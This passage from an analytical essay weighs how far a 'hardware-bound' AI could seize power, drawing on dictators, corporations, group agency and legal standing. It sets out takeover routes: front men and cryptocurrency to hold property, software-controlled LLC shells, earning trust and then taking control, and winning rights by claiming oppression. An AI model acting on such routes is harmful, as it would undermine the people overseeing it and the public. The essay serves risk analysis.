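Mortality explains a little more. Alexander the Great had conquered an empire from Greece to the Indus when he died at 32, and his generals divided it among themselves. A backup copy of himself would have helped him a lot. But the Ottoman and Qing dynasties replaced rulers who died for centuries, and their empires still stopped growing.

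The main obstacle to powerful people seems to have been other people with similar abilities and weapons. In September 1898 a British and Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought about 50,000 Sudanese at Omdurman. Its machine guns and artillery killed around 10,000 of them, and it lost fewer than 50 men. About two weeks later, Kitchener reached Fashoda, further up the Nile, and found a French officer with some 120 soldiers. Kitchener had more than ten times as many, but he didn't attack because the officer had France's backing. The two governments argued for weeks before the French withdrew.

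Rivalry and human ability therefore both help explain the limit. Human ability was enough to conquer people who were much worse armed, but not opponents who were just as well armed and organised. A hardware-bound AI of roughly human ability would meet the same kind of resistance. One that was much more capable than everyone else might not, but the human record includes no such case, because no ruler has been much cleverer than all of his enemies.

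It might also be possible to get past the limit without defeating anyone. Hadshar describes a company or country "outgrowing the world", which means growing faster than everyone else until it has nearly everything. A country that started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while all the others grew by 3% would have 99% of world output after about 25 years. No country has come close. Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution shrank as other countries built the same machines. Hadshar thinks outgrowing the world would be complicated but possible for a developer with a monopoly on advanced AI. Growth that fast would probably need an enormous machine workforce, which would be very hard to build without copying.

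The limit is also too high to be reassuring, since Mao's famine happened in China, which had only about a fifth of the world's people.

### Leaders and the organisations they lead

A dictator's power may belong to his organisation more than to him. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents, with beliefs and aims that do not simply reduce to those of their members.

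Suppose a council of three must decide whether to dismiss a general for disobedience. Anna thinks he disobeyed and that disobedience deserves dismissal. Boris agrees that he disobeyed but doesn't think this deserves dismissal. Clara thinks disobedience deserves dismissal but doesn't believe he disobeyed. Two of the three want to keep him, but two also think he disobeyed, and two think disobedience deserves dismissal. If the council's rules require it to vote on the reasons and then follow them, it will dismiss a general whom most of its members wanted to keep. A group that wants to be consistent over time will sometimes have to do this, so its decisions are those of the group rather than of a majority of its members.

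An organisation has weak versions of the advantages that copying gives an AI, which is a problem for the argument from human history. It acts in many places at once, keeps what its members learn in files and training courses, and can replace a member who dies. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. If the Soviet state held the power, rather than Stalin himself, his case shows what an organisation of millions can do and is weaker evidence about a single mind.

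However, some of the power does seem to have been Stalin's own. He died on 5 March 1953, and on 27 March his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, roughly half of the people in the camps. The party, police and files were the same as before his death. Jones and Olken's results suggest that the leader's share of power varies, and that more of it belongs to the organisation in a state with strong parties and a legislature.

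List and Pettit's account also implies that the AI counterpart of a dictator would be a hardware-bound AI at the head of an organisation, or an organisation made up of many hardware-bound AIs. Every human organisation so far, including those led by dictators, has consisted of minds that cannot be copied, so a group of hardware-bound AIs working together would not be safe merely because its members could not be copied.

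### Corporations and the case for AI risk

The standard argument that AI could take over has three steps. First, advanced AI systems will pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful. Second, many of those goals will be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely. Third, the systems will be able to take control of the future, because their greater intelligence will bring them more power and resources than humans have.

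In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace applies the argument that AI is an existential risk (x-risk), a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, such as maximising revenue, that are not the same as human welfare, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, they should destroy humanity or gradually take control of the future from it. Hardly anyone expects that, although corporations do cause real problems, so Grace thinks the argument "proves too much". A defender could reply that corporations are made of humans who rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace says the argument for AI risk would then need to include these points, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

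One reply is that Grace picked the wrong organisations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. The conclusion is less absurd when the argument includes governments. Governments have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, and some have murdered their own citizens on a vast scale.

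Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, describes how corporations differ from a superintelligence. Corporations do very well at work they can split among many people, such as designing an airliner, but little better than their best member at work they can't split. A company the size of Microsoft that entered its strongest player in a match of the board game Go in 2010 would probably still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

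Arbital also lists reasons why corporations don't pursue their aims very hard. Managers worry about going to prison or losing their friends. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the risk would get only a small part of the benefit. Every company also has to deal with competitors, governments, customers and suppliers whose people think as fast as its own staff and are often as clever. Dictators also had to deal with people who thought as fast as they did and were often as clever.

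The comparison on the AI side is with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. According to Arbital, it could differ from a corporation in several ways:

- It could think much faster than people or companies do.
- It could use one very large mind on a problem that people would have to discuss in words.
- It could improve its own basic methods of thinking, which a company cannot do to its employees' brains.
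- It could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself.
- It would actually want to kill everyone who might stop it, whereas even the staff of a tobacco company would object to being turned into paperclips.

Of these, only the copies depend directly on being copyable. A hardware-bound AI could be fast, large and ruthless. It could also try to improve itself, but this would be dangerous for it because it could not test changes on a copy first. Arbital's reply to Grace therefore still holds for hardware-bound AI if the device is fast or large enough. However, the list only describes what such an AI might be like and is not evidence that anyone will build one.

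AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion using Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence: collective, speed and quality. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, which comes from many minds working together. They lack speed superintelligence, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity in Einstein's place. A hardware-bound AI would be a single mind, so it would have no collective superintelligence unless it hired people or other machines, but it might be very fast or think of things that nobody else could. The fact that most corporations are harmless is therefore weak evidence that a very capable hardware-bound AI would be harmless.

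People have drawn different lessons from the comparison, mostly along political lines, according to the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can). The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless AI because they are unconsciously describing their own companies. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and AI could be alike. Everyone at Facebook knows that people value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this, and an AI might similarly understand human values without caring about them. But he thought it was bizarre to dismiss AI risk because of the likeness, as if the existence of stars showed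 that nobody could ever build a fusion power plant. Some of his readers replied that Chiang had been writing about capitalism. Alexander's reply doesn't answer Grace's objection, because she doesn't claim that the likeness makes AI safe, but asks what makes AI more dangerous than the organisations we already live with.

### What intelligence is worth without institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that greater intelligence alone would give an AI much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people who lived ten thousand years ago, but they can cross oceans in a few hours and change the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the knowledge, tools and other technology people have built up since, and they see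 AI as one more such technology. They therefore think people should worry less about how intelligent AI systems become and more about how much power those systems are given. They favour audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can do, and they expect controlling AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

Grace makes a similar case by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to millions of other people's discoveries and to the systems that let him trade with them. Clever people in Bob's society don't pull far ahead of him either. Grace estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than their voters. The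 physicist and mathematician John von Neumann was famously brilliant, but even with his help, the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, needed several years and more than a hundred thousand people.

Evidence about clever humans may say little about much cleverer machines. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* suggests a scale of intelligence on which a chimpanzee might score 60, a village idiot 90 and Einstein 100. If that is right, the range of human ability is narrow, and a machine could pass through it quickly. Grace disagrees, citing chess ratings. The best human players are about 2,000 points above the worst, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. With a 400-point gap, the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and did not beat the world champion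 until 1997, so they took about 40 years to cross the human range. Chess is only one skill, though, and computers have since become much better than the human champions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since an AI model was better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give more of their bonus to charity. But giving away part of a small bonus is a mild sacrifice, and many people enjoy giving to charity, so the result doesn't settle whether an AI could talk someone into ruining themselves.

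If power comes mostly from technology and institutions, copying would help an AI gain it, because a million instances could divide up research, share their results and build a technical community of their own. A hardware-bound AI would be more like von Neumann, who could contribute to a large project but could not replace it. It would have to get new weapons or factories from the human economy, which Grace thinks would usually mean working for other people and adding to knowledge that everyone shares.

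But the human economy is full of institutions that already have weapons and factories, and a single mind can come to direct one of them, as Stalin did although he could not have designed a tank. Narayanan and Kapoor's point therefore mostly weakens the fear of a machine that gains power alone through its own inventions, and leaves the fear of one that people put in charge. They think organisations would see an AI's faults in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. That is sensible and many organisations will probably do it, but a period of good service does not guarantee good behaviour later. The Frankish mayors of the palace, for example, had served for generations before one of them took the crown.

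### Acting without rights or property

The law does a lot to help humans gain power. Even a foreigner with no friends can usually open a bank account, rent an office, sue a supplier who cheats her and perhaps become a citizen. An AI can do none of these things in its own name. Grace imagines a world of ambitious AIs that don't hold property, vote or get paid, and that people generally treat with suspicion. When such an AI does valuable work, its owner gets the money. She thinks these disadvantages could keep it from gaining much power, even if it were somewhat more intelligent than humans.

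Some people have overcome a similar lack of standing. When the emperor of China died in 1861, his heir was five years old. The boy's mother, Cixi, could not take the throne because she was a woman, so she held audiences from behind a screen while her son sat in front of it. She dominated the government for most of the next 47 years. The eunuch Wei Zhongxian was less secure. In the 1620s he ran the secret police and much of the government for an emperor who preferred carpentry to governing. When that emperor died in 1627, his successor dismissed Wei, who hanged himself before the end of the year. An AI's position would be more like that of Wei, who had only one man's trust, than that of Cixi, who had a place in the imperial family that nobody could easily take away.

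An AI could also pay people to hold property for it, but no court would help it if they kept the money. Suppose it pays each front man £50,000 a year, and he expects the arrangement to last ten years. He would earn £500,000 by staying honest, so he has a financial reason to run off if he is holding more than that. To keep £100 million this way, the AI would need at least 200 front men. If each had a 1% chance of telling someone, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Criminals have the same problem, and they deal with it by using relatives and threatening violence. An AI has no relatives, but it might avoid part of the problem by holding cryptocurrency, which it could control with a password instead of a bank account. It would still need people to buy a building or hire guards.

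A company might be a better front than a person. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might already let software control a company. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that made it follow the software's decisions, and then leave, so that it had no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, since many American states dissolve a company that stays without members. If it did work, the AI could own things and sign contracts through the company, though a legislature could close the gap once anybody tried it.

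The simplest intermediary is the AI's owner, who has every right that the AI lacks. Andon Labs filled this role for Luna. Acting through its owner gives an AI nearly all the standing it could need, but the owner can legally end the arrangement. The AI would gain power of its own only if the owner stopped overruling it, perhaps because its decisions kept making money.

An AI would also be easier to remove than a president because it has no legal standing, so nobody needs a trial to switch it off. This could change if people came to believe that AIs deserved rights. Grace worries that persuasive AIs might win power by claiming to be an oppressed minority, and users campaigned for GPT-4o without any prompting from it. An AI's claim to be oppressed might also be true, and a legislature would find it difficult to tell.
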